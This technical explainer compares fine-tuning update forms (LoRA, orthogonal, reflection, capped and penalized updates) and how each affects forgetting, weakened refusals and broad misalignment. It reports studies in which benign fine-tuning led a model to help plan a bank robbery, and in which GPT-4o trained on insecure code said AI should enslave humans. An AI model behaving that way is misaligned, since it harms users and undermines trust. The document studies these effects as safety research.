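# How the form of a fine-tuning update affects its unintended side effects

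## What is an update, and what counts as a side effect?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network already trained on a large body of data, usually to change something specific. A developer might fine-tune a general language model to solve mathematics problems, write in a house style, or drop an outdated fact. The training often changes other things too. A model that improves at mathematics may get worse at following instructions, and a model trained on harmless requests may start answering dangerous ones that it used to refuse. Engineers can carry out the same fine-tuning in several mathematically different ways, and researchers disagree about how much the choice affects these unwanted changes.

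### Weights and updates

A language model stores most of what it has learned in weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A weight matrix W turns an input vector x (a list of numbers) into an output vector Wx. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 3) turns (1, 1) into (4, 3). In a real model, the vectors have thousands of entries and represent something closer to meaning. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats one matrix in a middle layer as a memory. The matrix takes the vector for "Space Needle" as a key and returns a value that leads the model to write "Seattle".

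Write W₀ for the matrix before fine-tuning and W* for the matrix after it. The update is the difference, ΔW = W* − W₀, so the tuned matrix computes

W*x = W₀x + ΔWx.

Side effects come from the last term, ΔWx. Training picks ΔW so that this shift helps on the training examples, but the same ΔW acts on every other input too. An unrelated input therefore gets an unintended shift unless ΔWx is zero or later layers cancel it.

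Most updates come from one of two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts x with finished answers y and trains the model to imitate those answers. Training lowers −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y for prompt x.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a reward rates them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the loss as −A(x, y) log π(y | x), which looks like the supervised fine-tuning loss multiplied by A. This factor, the advantage, is the reward of an answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, so training makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. RL also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that y comes from the model itself, so training mostly reweights answers the model might have written anyway.

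### The size and shape of an update

Two small updates, M and N, illustrate a few standard quantities that describe a matrix. M has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and N has rows (4, 0) and (0, 3).

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. The second row of M is twice the first, so M has rank 1, while N has rank 2.

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into separate channels. Each channel takes the part of the input along one direction, multiplies it by a strength, and outputs the result along another direction. The strengths are the singular values, and the directions are the singular vectors. M has singular values 5 and 0, and N has 4 and 3. The rank is the number of singular values above zero.

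The Frobenius norm measures a matrix's total size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This gives √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5 for M and √(16 + 9) = 5 for N. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. It is 5 for M and 4 for N.

M and N are equally large updates by the Frobenius norm. M turns the input (2, −1) into (0, 0), so the tuned matrix gives the same output as before for any input along that direction, whereas N changes the output for every nonzero input. This is the intuition behind the hope that low-rank updates cause fewer side effects. It may not hold in a real model, because inputs rarely line up with the untouched directions. M also has a larger effect along the one direction where it acts than N has along any direction.

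All of these describe weights. Change in the outputs is usually measured by the KL divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 50 percent each before fine-tuning, and 90 and 10 percent afterwards. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the old distribution to the new one is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. In the opposite order it is about 0.37, so a reported KL value is hard to interpret without knowing the order, and the prompts used matter just as much. Shenfeld and colleagues, for instance, put the original model first and average over prompts from the new task. A large change to the weights can produce a small KL divergence if it lies along directions that barely affect the outputs on those prompts, and a small change can also produce a large divergence.

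### Form, penalty and optimizer

When one fine-tuned model loses less than another, at least three choices might explain the difference, and papers often vary more than one of them at once.

The form of an update is its parameterization. Full fine-tuning lets every entry of ΔW change freely. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes W₀ and builds ΔW as the product of two thin matrices, which caps its rank, commonly at around 8, 16 or 32. Orthogonal fine-tuning multiplies W₀ by a rotation-like matrix, and a bounded update uses a formula that limits its size. The form rules out some updates and affects which of the remaining ones training finds. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives the step that LoRA takes in the full weight matrix and shows that it is the ordinary gradient filtered through the current thin matrices. So even with the same data and learning rate,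 LoRA generally moves the weights in a different direction than full fine-tuning does.

A developer can also keep the form of the update the same and penalize or forbid some changes to the model. A KL penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of a reference model. A trust region limits how far the model may move, in total or in one step. Limits can also apply to weights; one baseline in Meng and colleagues' experiments is plain fine-tuning of a single layer with a cap on how much each weight may change. A KL penalty can be combined with any parameterization, so comparing LoRA with a KL penalty to full fine-tuning without one varies both the parameterization and the penalty.

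An update also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, and on its learning rate, which scales those steps. AdamW is the common choice and Muon a newer one. Changing only the optimizer, while keeping the form of the update fixed, can change how much a model forgets. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that when Llama 2-7B was fully fine-tuned on mathematics and then tested on commonsense reasoning, the model trained with Muon learned less mathematics and forgot more than the one trained with Adam. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) finds a more general pattern. Full fine-tuning with the optimizer used in pretraining balanced learning and forgetting better than full fine-tuning with another optimizer and, after a proper sweep of learning rates, better than LoRA. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) finds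 an exception in experiments with 60-million-parameter models. AdamW was the better fine-tuning optimizer for models pretrained with AdamW, but models pretrained with Muon ended up in nearly the same place under either optimizer.

The learning rate is the more common confounder. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) retested nine LoRA variants that had been reported to improve on the original. The variants worked best at different learning rates, and once each had a suitable one, they all peaked within 1 to 2 percent of each other. The effect of a badly chosen learning rate can therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of the form. These results measure performance on the target, so they do not show that the variants' side effects match. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar result for LoRA and full fine-tuning in classifying prompts as safe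 or unsafe. With data, scale and adapted layers held equal, the gap was small, and on one architecture, an encoder, it vanished when both learning rates were tuned by the same method.

### Lost abilities

A side effect is any change in behavior outside the target. The most studied one is forgetting, where the model gets worse at things it could do before.

The most direct check is the loss on general text, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). If the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.1, the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from about 13.5 to 12.2 percent. The loss is sensitive to small changes but gives little information about what the model has lost. Benchmark scores are easier to interpret, and many papers use both. For example, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tests its LoRA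 models on general text from FineWeb and WikiText-103 and on the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and finds little or no effect.

Benchmark averages can hide losses. If a model forgets twelve answers out of a hundred and learns twelve others, its score stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures forgetting question by question, as the share that the model got right before training and wrong after.

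On multiple-choice tests some of those flips are only lucky guesses that stopped being lucky. Assuming that a model which does not know the answer guesses evenly among k options, the expected share of such flips is (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b), where a and b are the accuracies before and after. With four options and an accuracy of 70 percent both times, that comes to 3 percent, so the twelve lost answers shrink to about nine. (The paper's own example, a fall from 80 to 70 percent, gives a corrected figure of about 6 percent, but the formula yields 8.)

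Even a corrected count does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialized in programming sometimes answered a question about US presidents and then went on to write code, which made the answer hard to extract.

### Changed facts and refusals nearby

Some side effects occur close to the update's target, where a broad benchmark can miss them completely. Model editing, the practice of changing a single fact inside a model, has the most precise tests for these. Suppose an edit inserts the false claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. A specificity test then prompts the model about similar people whose fields should not have changed, such as the physicist Robert Millikan. The Neighborhood Score of Meng and colleagues is the share of such prompts on which the model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the inserted one.

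The size of the measured side effect depends heavily on the test prompts. In the same paper, plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL lowered accuracy on randomly drawn unrelated facts only from 24.2 to 23.2 percent. On neighboring subjects, using the paper's own set of edits, the score fell from 78.1 to 40.4. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) makes the test even stricter by putting the edited statement before the neighborhood prompt, so that the model reads about Curie and medicine just before completing a sentence about Millikan.

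Refusals can shift similarly. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how to rob a bank, and it refused. After 200 steps of LoRA training on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, it began to plan the robbery. After 200 steps on GSM8K instead, it still refused. Both runs used the same form of update and the same learning rate, so the different results came from the training data.

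The study's measure is harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with, as judged by a second model. It rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of 138 fine-tuned models. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed it by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so when a paper compares two kinds of update on one run each, the difference may be due to the seed.

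A refusal test also needs harmless prompts, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) therefore uses 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones. It uses a judge model to identify refusals, because searching for stock refusal phrases undercounts them in fine-tuned models.

### New broad tendencies

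The strangest side effects are new behaviors far from the target of the update. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave violent advice in response to innocent questions. They call this emergent misalignment. To measure it, they asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They discarded incoherent answers and had a judge model rate the harm in the rest from 0 to 100. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original GPT-4o.

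This differs from weakened refusal. Models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not develop the broader malicious behavior. A study that measures only one of these effects can easily miss the other.

A rate based on eight questions and one judge is a rough measure, and it changes with the questions, the judge and the cutoff. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Fine-tuning must have caused the change, both the prompt and the harmful content must lie outside the training domain, and a drop in competence alone does not count. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice does not qualify if it only gives more bad medical advice.

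One study's benchmark scores eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on 3,202 items. For nearly every harmful dataset, the study also includes a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers. Models with almost the same overall rate of misbehavior misbehaved in quite different ways, so two updates with the same overall misalignment score may still have different side effects.

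### The central question

At an equal change in the target behavior, does the form of the update alter what else changes?

Comparisons of side effects need to account for how much each update learned. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics in many different ways and tracked a general score that averages instruction following, factual questions and reasoning. Full fine-tuning gained 15.3 points on mathematics and lost 12.7 on the general score. LoRA at rank 8 gained 7.2 and lost 7.8. LoRA did less damage overall, but it learned less than half as much and lost more per point gained (about 1.08 points, compared with 0.83 for full fine-tuning).

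A more informative comparison from the same experiments is between orthogonal fine-tuning and MiSS, a relative of LoRA. One configuration of each scored exactly 46.93 percent on mathematics, but the general score fell by 2.6 points with orthogonal fine-tuning and by 14.2 with MiSS. This is the kind of difference in side effects that this report examines, although the MiSS run trained 89 million parameters and the orthogonal run only 17.6 million. Matching the target score alone also does not rule out the learning rate as the cause.

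It can also be hard to tell whether two updates taught the model equally well. In Meng and colleagues' editing experiments on the model GPT-J, plain fine-tuning made the new fact stick in 100 percent of cases, and fine-tuning with capped weight changes did so in 99.6 percent. The capped version kept 78.6 percent of neighboring facts right, compared with 10.3 percent for the plain version. But when the prompt was reworded, the capped version produced the new fact 47.9 percent of the time, compared with 96.6 percent for the plain version. The cap may have protected neighboring facts partly by teaching the model less.

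Which form of update does less harm can also depend on the side effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) notes that low-rank LoRA tends to preserve old abilities better than full fine-tuning. In its own experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, however, training on covertly insecure code produced broad misalignment with low-rank updates and hardly any with full fine-tuning.

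## What does each kind of update allow and forbid?

The formula for an update determines which changes training can make. Full fine-tuning leaves every entry of ΔW free, so it can change the matrix in any way. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that means about 16.8 million free numbers. Engineers usually restrain full fine-tuning with a small learning rate, but Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* that this only implicitly favors weights near the original ones. The other methods build a restriction into the formula or add one to the training.

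### Low-rank updates

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replaced the free ΔW with a product:

W* = W₀ + sBA.

B is a tall matrix with r columns, A is a wide matrix with r rows, and s is a fixed scale. At rank 8, A and B together have 65,536 trained numbers for the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, about 0.4 percent of the number in the full matrix. A starts random and B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

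The formula limits the update to rank r or less. An input perpendicular to all r rows of A gets the same output as before. For any other input, the update adds a weighted sum of the r columns of B to the output. Training sets the rows of A, so the engineer doesn't decide which inputs are unaffected. The formula doesn't limit the size of the update.

The scale is s = α/r, where α is a constant. It affects how fast training moves but not which updates are possible, since doubling B makes up for halving s. Hu and colleagues note that with the Adam optimizer, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. They divide by r so that changing the rank requires less retuning. Later experiments cited by He and colleagues favor α = 2r, which keeps s at 2 for every rank. If α is fixed at 16, s falls from 2 at rank 8 to 1/16 at rank 256, so a comparison across ranks also varies the scale.

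Some LoRA variants can exceed LoRA's rank limit, so the change they make to the weights need not be low-rank. He et al. describe LoHa and ReLoRA. LoHa multiplies two low-rank products entry by entry and can reach rank r². ReLoRA repeatedly merges the trained product into the weights and starts a new one.

DoRA is a less obvious case. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, split the weights into lengths and directions, and train both:

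W* = diag(m) N(W₀ + sBA).

In DoRA, N rescales each row of the weight matrix to length 1, and the trained vector m sets the new lengths. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) uses this version, while Liu and colleagues normalize columns. The motivation came from an image-and-text model, where LoRA tended to change lengths and directions together, while full fine-tuning could change one a lot and the other only a little. DoRA adds only one trained number per row, but its update is no longer guaranteed to be low-rank. For example, raising every length by 10 percent changes the matrix by 0.1W₀, which usually has full rank and affects every input.

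PiSSA and MiLoRA keep LoRA's product but start it somewhere else. Both take the singular value decomposition of W₀, put r of its components into BA, and freeze the remainder:

W* = W_res + sBA, where W_res = W₀ − sB₀A₀.

*PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) trains the r strongest components, while *MiLoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains the r weakest. Both papers assume that the strongest components hold the most important knowledge. PiSSA trains them for that reason, because the model should then fit new data faster, whereas MiLoRA leaves them unchanged for the same reason.

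The total update is s(BA − B₀A₀), the difference of two rank-r matrices, so its rank can be as high as 2r. But the product BA starts with its full rank taken up by components of the pretrained weights, so PiSSA can learn only by altering the strongest components, and MiLoRA only by altering the weakest. MiLoRA's product can still move into the strong directions during training. Wang and colleagues considered preventing this but decided to rely on the starting point alone.

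### Rotations and reflections

Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) multiplies instead of adding:

W* = W₀R, where RᵀR = I.

R rotates the input before W₀ acts on it, without changing any lengths or angles. (Qiu and colleagues write RW₀, but their layer computes Wᵀx, so their rotation acts on the input too.) Each row of W₀ holds the weights of one output neuron, so OFT cannot change the length of any neuron's weight vector, the angle between any two neurons' weight vectors, or the singular values of W₀.

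Training needs a way to adjust R without ever leaving the set of rotations. The usual answer is the Cayley transform,

R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹,

where Q is skew-symmetric, meaning that Qᵀ = −Q. Training can set the entries above the diagonal of Q to anything, the entries below are their negatives, and the formula always returns a rotation. Q = 0 gives R = I, the unchanged model. For small Q, R is close to I + 2Q, so a small rotation is nearly the additive update 2W₀Q. The transform can't produce reflections.

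A full rotation of 4,096 inputs has about 8.4 million free numbers, so both the original method and OFTv2, the faster successor introduced in *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (2025), divide the inputs into blocks and rotate each block separately. With blocks of 32, the count drops to 63,488, almost the same as LoRA at rank 8. R then can't mix inputs from different blocks, but the update W₀(R − I) can still have full rank, so it can change the layer's output for every nonzero input vector.

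The guarantee is also slightly weaker in practice, because OFTv2 replaces the matrix inverse with a truncated infinite series, which makes R only approximately orthogonal. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality*, measured the error ‖RᵀR − I‖ in 5,184 trained blocks and found values from 0.00000013 to 0.014 at the default setting. An error of 0.01 lets R stretch an input by at most half a percent. Their method trains the simpler form W(I + S), with S skew-symmetric, and restores exact orthogonality whenever S grows past a chosen size.

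OFT preserves the angles between neurons because Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that these angles carry much of a network's knowledge. In a toy experiment on flower images, they could reconstruct a picture almost perfectly from angles alone, but not from magnitudes. When they removed OFT's orthogonality constraint, their image generator stopped producing realistic images. Bini, Roth and colleagues (2024) also compared OFT with an unconstrained version in *ETHER*, but found no significant difference in control or training stability. They attribute OFT's benefits to multiplying the weights rather than to preserving angles. Given this disagreement, it is unclear whether preserving angles is responsible for the benefits, and all of these experiments were on image models.

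Reflections give another way to build an orthogonal matrix. A Householder reflection, I − 2uuᵀ with u of length 1, flips the part of the input along u and leaves the rest alone. Yuan, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Bridging The Gap between Low-rank and Orthogonal Adaptation via Householder Reflection Adaptation*, chain r of them together in a method called HRA:

W* = W₀(I − 2u₁u₁ᵀ)(I − 2u₂u₂ᵀ)···(I − 2uᵣuᵣᵀ).

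HRA's chain of r Householder reflections equals I plus a matrix of rank at most r. The update is therefore both low-rank and orthogonal, though papers often present these as competing categories. It preserves the weight matrix's singular values, and an input perpendicular to all r reflection vectors gets the same output as before.

ETHER uses a single reflection, H = I − 2uuᵀ. The Frobenius distance between H and I is exactly 2 for any unit vector u, so training can alter the direction of the change but not its size. Bini, Roth and colleagues see this as protection against runaway training, even at high learning rates. It also rules out small changes, because a reflection can't approach the identity. Their relaxed version, ETHER+, uses I − uuᵀ + vvᵀ, which becomes the identity when u = v. ETHER+ is not orthogonal in general, but its distance from the identity is at most 2.

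### Caps on the size of the update

Bini, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Decoupling Angles and Strength in Low-Rank Adaptation*, combine a cap like ETHER's with LoRA's adjustable rank. Their method, DeLoRA, writes BA as a sum of r rank-one terms and scales each term to size 1:

(λ‖W₀‖/r) Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ/(‖bᵢ‖‖aᵢ‖).

The r terms together have a Frobenius norm of at most r, so the norm of the whole expression can't exceed λ‖W₀‖. A large learning rate can change the directions sharply but can't make the terms larger.

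DeLoRA's cap can grow because λ is also trained. The paper acknowledges that the update is unbounded in theory but reports that it did not grow out of control in practice. The normalized terms can't start at zero, so DeLoRA subtracts a frozen copy of their starting value from W₀. The actual update is the difference between the current terms and that copy, and it could in principle reach twice the cap even if λ doesn't change.

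A method can also cap the size of a rotation. A constrained version of OFT by Qiu and colleagues requires ‖R − I‖ ≤ ε and enforces this by pulling Q back into range during training. Some adapters built for unlearning limit the update with a sine function instead.

### Penalties and trust regions

A penalty leaves every update possible and makes some of them expensive. The simplest one adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ stands for all the trained weights, θ₀ for their original values, and λ now for the strength of the penalty. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) recommended this L2 penalty as the standard baseline for image classifiers, after finding it much more effective than the usual penalty on the size of the weights. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) applies it as a separate step,

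θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ),

where η is the learning rate. Each step moves every weight a fixed fraction of the way home.

Ordinary weight decay pulls the trained weights toward zero: θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ. This can protect the original model or damage it, depending on the form of the update. In full fine-tuning, it pulls the model's weights toward zero rather than toward their original values. In LoRA, it shrinks A and B, so the product BA shrinks too and the model moves back toward W₀. In PiSSA, A and B start out holding the strongest components of the original matrix, so weight decay would shrink those components, though Meng, Wang and Zhang used none.

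A fine-tuned model can stay close to its original weights and still behave differently. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* trained models to stop using some of the rules they had learned. A strong pull toward θ₀ stopped the weights from drifting further and preserved the models' internal representations, but even this small displacement was enough to keep the rules almost entirely suppressed. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies how a model picks up a hidden bias, such as a fondness for cats, from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. With an L1 or L2 penalty on a rank-256 adapter, the model absorbed the bias about as strongly as with an unpenalized rank-8 adapter, or more strongly.

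A KL penalty measures drift in the outputs instead, averaged over prompts that the developer has to choose. The penalty can also be implicit, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO is derived from reward maximization with a KL penalty, and its β parameter sets that penalty's weight.

A trust region limits how far the model can move instead of penalizing the movement. If the limit applies only to each training step, the model can still end up far from where it started after many steps. Some model-editing methods restrict the update more selectively by projecting it so that it has no effect on a chosen set of inputs.

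### One change made in several ways

A two-by-two example shows how the updates differ. Let W₀ have rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so its singular values are 3 and 1. The input (1, 0) stands for the target prompt and (0, 1) for an unrelated one. Fine-tuning should raise the second output for (1, 0) from 0 to 0.6.

The most direct solution is a rank-one update that adds 0.6 in the lower left corner, giving the rows (3, 0) and (0.6, 1). The output for (1, 0) becomes (3, 0.6), and the output for (0, 1) doesn't change. The singular values change to about 3.07 and 0.98.

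OFT can rotate the second row, (0, 1), but can't lengthen it, so making its first entry 0.6 means turning the row, for example to (0.6, 0.8). That requires a rotation with sine 0.6 and cosine 0.8, which the Cayley transform produces when the free entry of Q has size 1/3. The same rotation also turns the first row from (3, 0) to (2.4, −1.8). The singular values are still exactly 3 and 1, but the output for the unrelated input changes from (0, 1) to (−1.8, 0.8). A target of 1.2 would be impossible, because the second row has length 1 and no entry can be larger than that.

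The table also covers a rotation applied to the output instead of the input, and the additive update with its Frobenius norm capped at 0.3.

| Update | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Singular values | Frobenius norm of ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 3, 1 | 0 |
| Additive, rank one | (3, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 3.07, 0.98 | 0.6 |
| Rotation of the input | (2.4, 0.6) | (−1.8, 0.8) | 3, 1 | 2.0 |
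| Rotation of the output | (2.94, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.98) | 3, 1 | 0.64 |
| Additive, capped at 0.3 | (3, 0.3) | (0, 1) | 3.02, 0.99 | 0.3 |

An update can preserve a property of the weights and still change the model's behavior. The input rotation keeps the singular values exactly but greatly changes the output for the unrelated input (0, 1), while the additive update does the reverse. The two rotations preserve the same singular values, yet they have very different effects on (0, 1).

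Here the cap halves the target change without protecting anything, because the uncapped additive update already had no effect on (0, 1). An L2 penalty can also halve the change. Minimizing (d − 0.6)² + d², where d is the added entry, gives d = 0.3. DeLoRA could get past the cap by learning a larger λ.

A KL penalty compares probabilities, so we treat the two outputs as scores for two possible answers and apply a softmax. After the input rotation, KL(original ‖ updated) is about 0.05 on (1, 0) and 0.19 on (0, 1). A penalty computed only on (1, 0) misses the larger change. The output for (1, 0) depends only on the first column of W, so under full fine-tuning this penalty doesn't restrict the second column, which alone determines the output for (0, 1). The penalty protects (0, 1) only if the sample includes inputs like it.

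LoRA can represent the additive update exactly, but training may not reach it. Suppose training minimizes the squared error on the target output by gradient descent in very small steps. Full fine-tuning then produces exactly the additive update, because the second column never receives a gradient. LoRA's result depends on the random start of A. If A starts as (1, 0.5) with s = 1, the unrelated output ends up at about (0, 1.27). PiSSA at rank 1 leaves it at (0, 1). MiLoRA moves it to about (0, 1.13), because the unrelated input in this example lies along the weak component that MiLoRA trains. Other unrelated inputs would give a different ranking.

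### What the example leaves out

The example favors the additive update because the two inputs are perpendicular, whereas real inputs overlap. If the unrelated input were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the additive update would shift the second output by 0.36.

The two-dimensional example also understates the freedom that rotations have. A rotation in two dimensions has a single free parameter, so meeting the target leaves almost no choice about the side effect. In thousands of dimensions, many rotations meet the same target, and some of them may barely affect the inputs that occur in practice.

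Real rotations are often much smaller too. If the target were 0.06 instead of 0.6, the unrelated output would move only to about (−0.18, 1), but that shift is still three times the target change. A smaller rotation reduces the side effect roughly in proportion to what the model learns, but doesn't remove it.

OFT keeps the singular values exactly fixed, but additive updates to large matrices hardly change them even without that constraint, which further narrows the contrast. Li and colleagues show that a small update in a random direction typically changes the singular values about 1/√n as much as it changes the weights, where n is the larger dimension of the matrix. For n = 4,096, that is 1.6 percent, compared with about 12 percent for the additive update in the example. In their trained Llama models, the ratio was 3 to 4 percent for LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, and about 11 percent for MiLoRA.

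Finally, the example has one layer, whereas the later layers of a real model can amplify a small disturbance as well as cancel it.

### Which parts of the model stay frozen

Each of these formulas applies to a single matrix, and a method's guarantees cover only the matrices it adapts. A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. An embedding table at the start turns tokens into vectors, and an output layer at the end turns vectors into scores for the next token. The model also has small normalization layers and bias terms. Full fine-tuning normally trains all of these parts.

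LoRA usually leaves the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization layers frozen. Hu and colleagues also froze the MLP layers, adapting only attention matrices. Qiu and colleagues restricted OFT to attention weights to match LoRA. The main PiSSA experiments adapted all the linear layers in attention and MLP blocks, but the HRA mathematics experiments adapted only the query and value matrices in attention, as Li and colleagues point out. A comparison between published PiSSA and HRA scores therefore partly reflects which layers each method trained.

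Freezing a layer keeps its weights constant, but its outputs can still change because earlier layers can change its inputs. Freezing does rule out some direct edits. For example, full fine-tuning can make a word more likely in many contexts by editing that word's row in the output layer. If the output layer is frozen, LoRA can only do this by changing the vectors that reach that layer.

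## How can two kinds of update be compared fairly?

If a model forgets less under one training method than another, it may only be because it learned less. At a learning rate of zero, for example, every kind of update leaves the original model intact. In an extreme case from their benchmark, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with VeRA, a relative of LoRA that trains only a few scaling vectors. The model's general score barely changed (+0.04 points), which on its own looks like excellent retention, but its medical score fell by 17.9 points.

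### The retention frontier

A retention frontier lets an experimenter compare methods at equal target performance. The experimenter trains models with each method at many settings and records each run's gain on the target and its loss elsewhere. A run is on its method's frontier if no other run of that method does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. The numbers in this table are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

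| Learning rate | A: target gain | A: loss elsewhere | B: target gain | B: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 9 | 3 | 25 |

A study that ran both methods at 3 × 10⁻⁵ would find that A lost 1 point and B lost 6. A would look better even per point gained (0.25 points lost against 0.6), because the last points of improvement bring the largest losses and only B got that far. When gains are equal, though, both methods lose 1 point for a gain of 4, and A loses more for a gain of 10 (9 points against 6). They can't yet be compared at a gain of 8, because B has no run there. That would require testing more learning rates between B's first two. B's last two runs are off its frontier, because its run at 3 × 10⁻⁵ gained more and lost less than either.

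Li and colleagues built frontiers this way from real training runs. They trained six methods on mathematics at three sizes and five learning rates, with three random seeds each. They plotted each combination as one point, showing accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems against the rise in loss on 200 Wikipedia documents. Picking the best of many runs favors lucky ones, so they also picked one learning rate for each method and size and retested those models on 1,319 separate problems.

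When two frontiers cross, neither method is better overall. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, suggest two ways to pick a single run. One maximizes the target gain minus the average loss elsewhere, which gives a point of target gain the same weight as a point of average loss. The other maximizes the target gain while keeping forgetting within a fixed limit.

The amount of forgetting allowed can decide the result. Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer. With at most 2 points of forgetting allowed, supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 points on bar exam questions and self-distillation gained 8.6. With 3 points allowed, supervised fine-tuning still gained 7.3, but self-distillation gained 18.5.

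### Learning rates

A learning rate shared by two methods can favor one of them by accident. Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B on mathematics with plain LoRA and with PiSSA, the variant that starts from the strongest components of the original weights. In the runs with a batch size of 64, the ranking depended entirely on the rate:

| Learning rate | LoRA accuracy (%) | PiSSA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
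| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| Best rate for each | 20.5 | 20.7 |

A researcher who tested only the first rate could report PiSSA as a large improvement. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the curvature of the loss, because sharper curvature makes large steps overshoot. On another model, Qwen3-0.6B, the loss curved about ten times as sharply around PiSSA's starting point as around LoRA's, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower.

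Plain LoRA caught up with this variant after tuning, as it did with the others they tested. But 46 of the 64 earlier LoRA papers they surveyed reported results at a fixed learning rate. They note that some variants they didn't test have beaten LoRA even in broad sweeps.

LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in a similar way. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, swept the learning rate separately for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512.

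In one study, LoRA matched full fine-tuning's final loss on instruction and reasoning data only when it was applied to all the layers, especially the MLP layers, and had enough trainable parameters for the amount of data. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA would therefore learn too slowly at a rate that suits full fine-tuning, and could seem to forget less for that reason alone. The study measured loss and reward, so it doesn't show whether the side effects match too.

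Even the tenfold rule can mislead. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* followed it when comparing the two methods on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 seeds each. On the encoder, full fine-tuning scored 2.06 points higher, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.17 to 2.95. The methods would count as equivalent, under a criterion set in advance, only if the whole interval lay within 2 points of zero. The interval crossed that limit, so the result was inconclusive.

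The study then tested six learning rates per method on separate validation data and chose a quarter of the original rate for both. The tenfold ratio between the methods' rates was right, but both rates had been too high, which lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. At the new rates LoRA led by 0.37 points, with an interval from 0 to 0.75, well inside the margin for equivalence. The standard deviation across LoRA's seeds also fell from 1.99 points to 0.65. This result covers accuracy on one task, and the study didn't retune the decoder.

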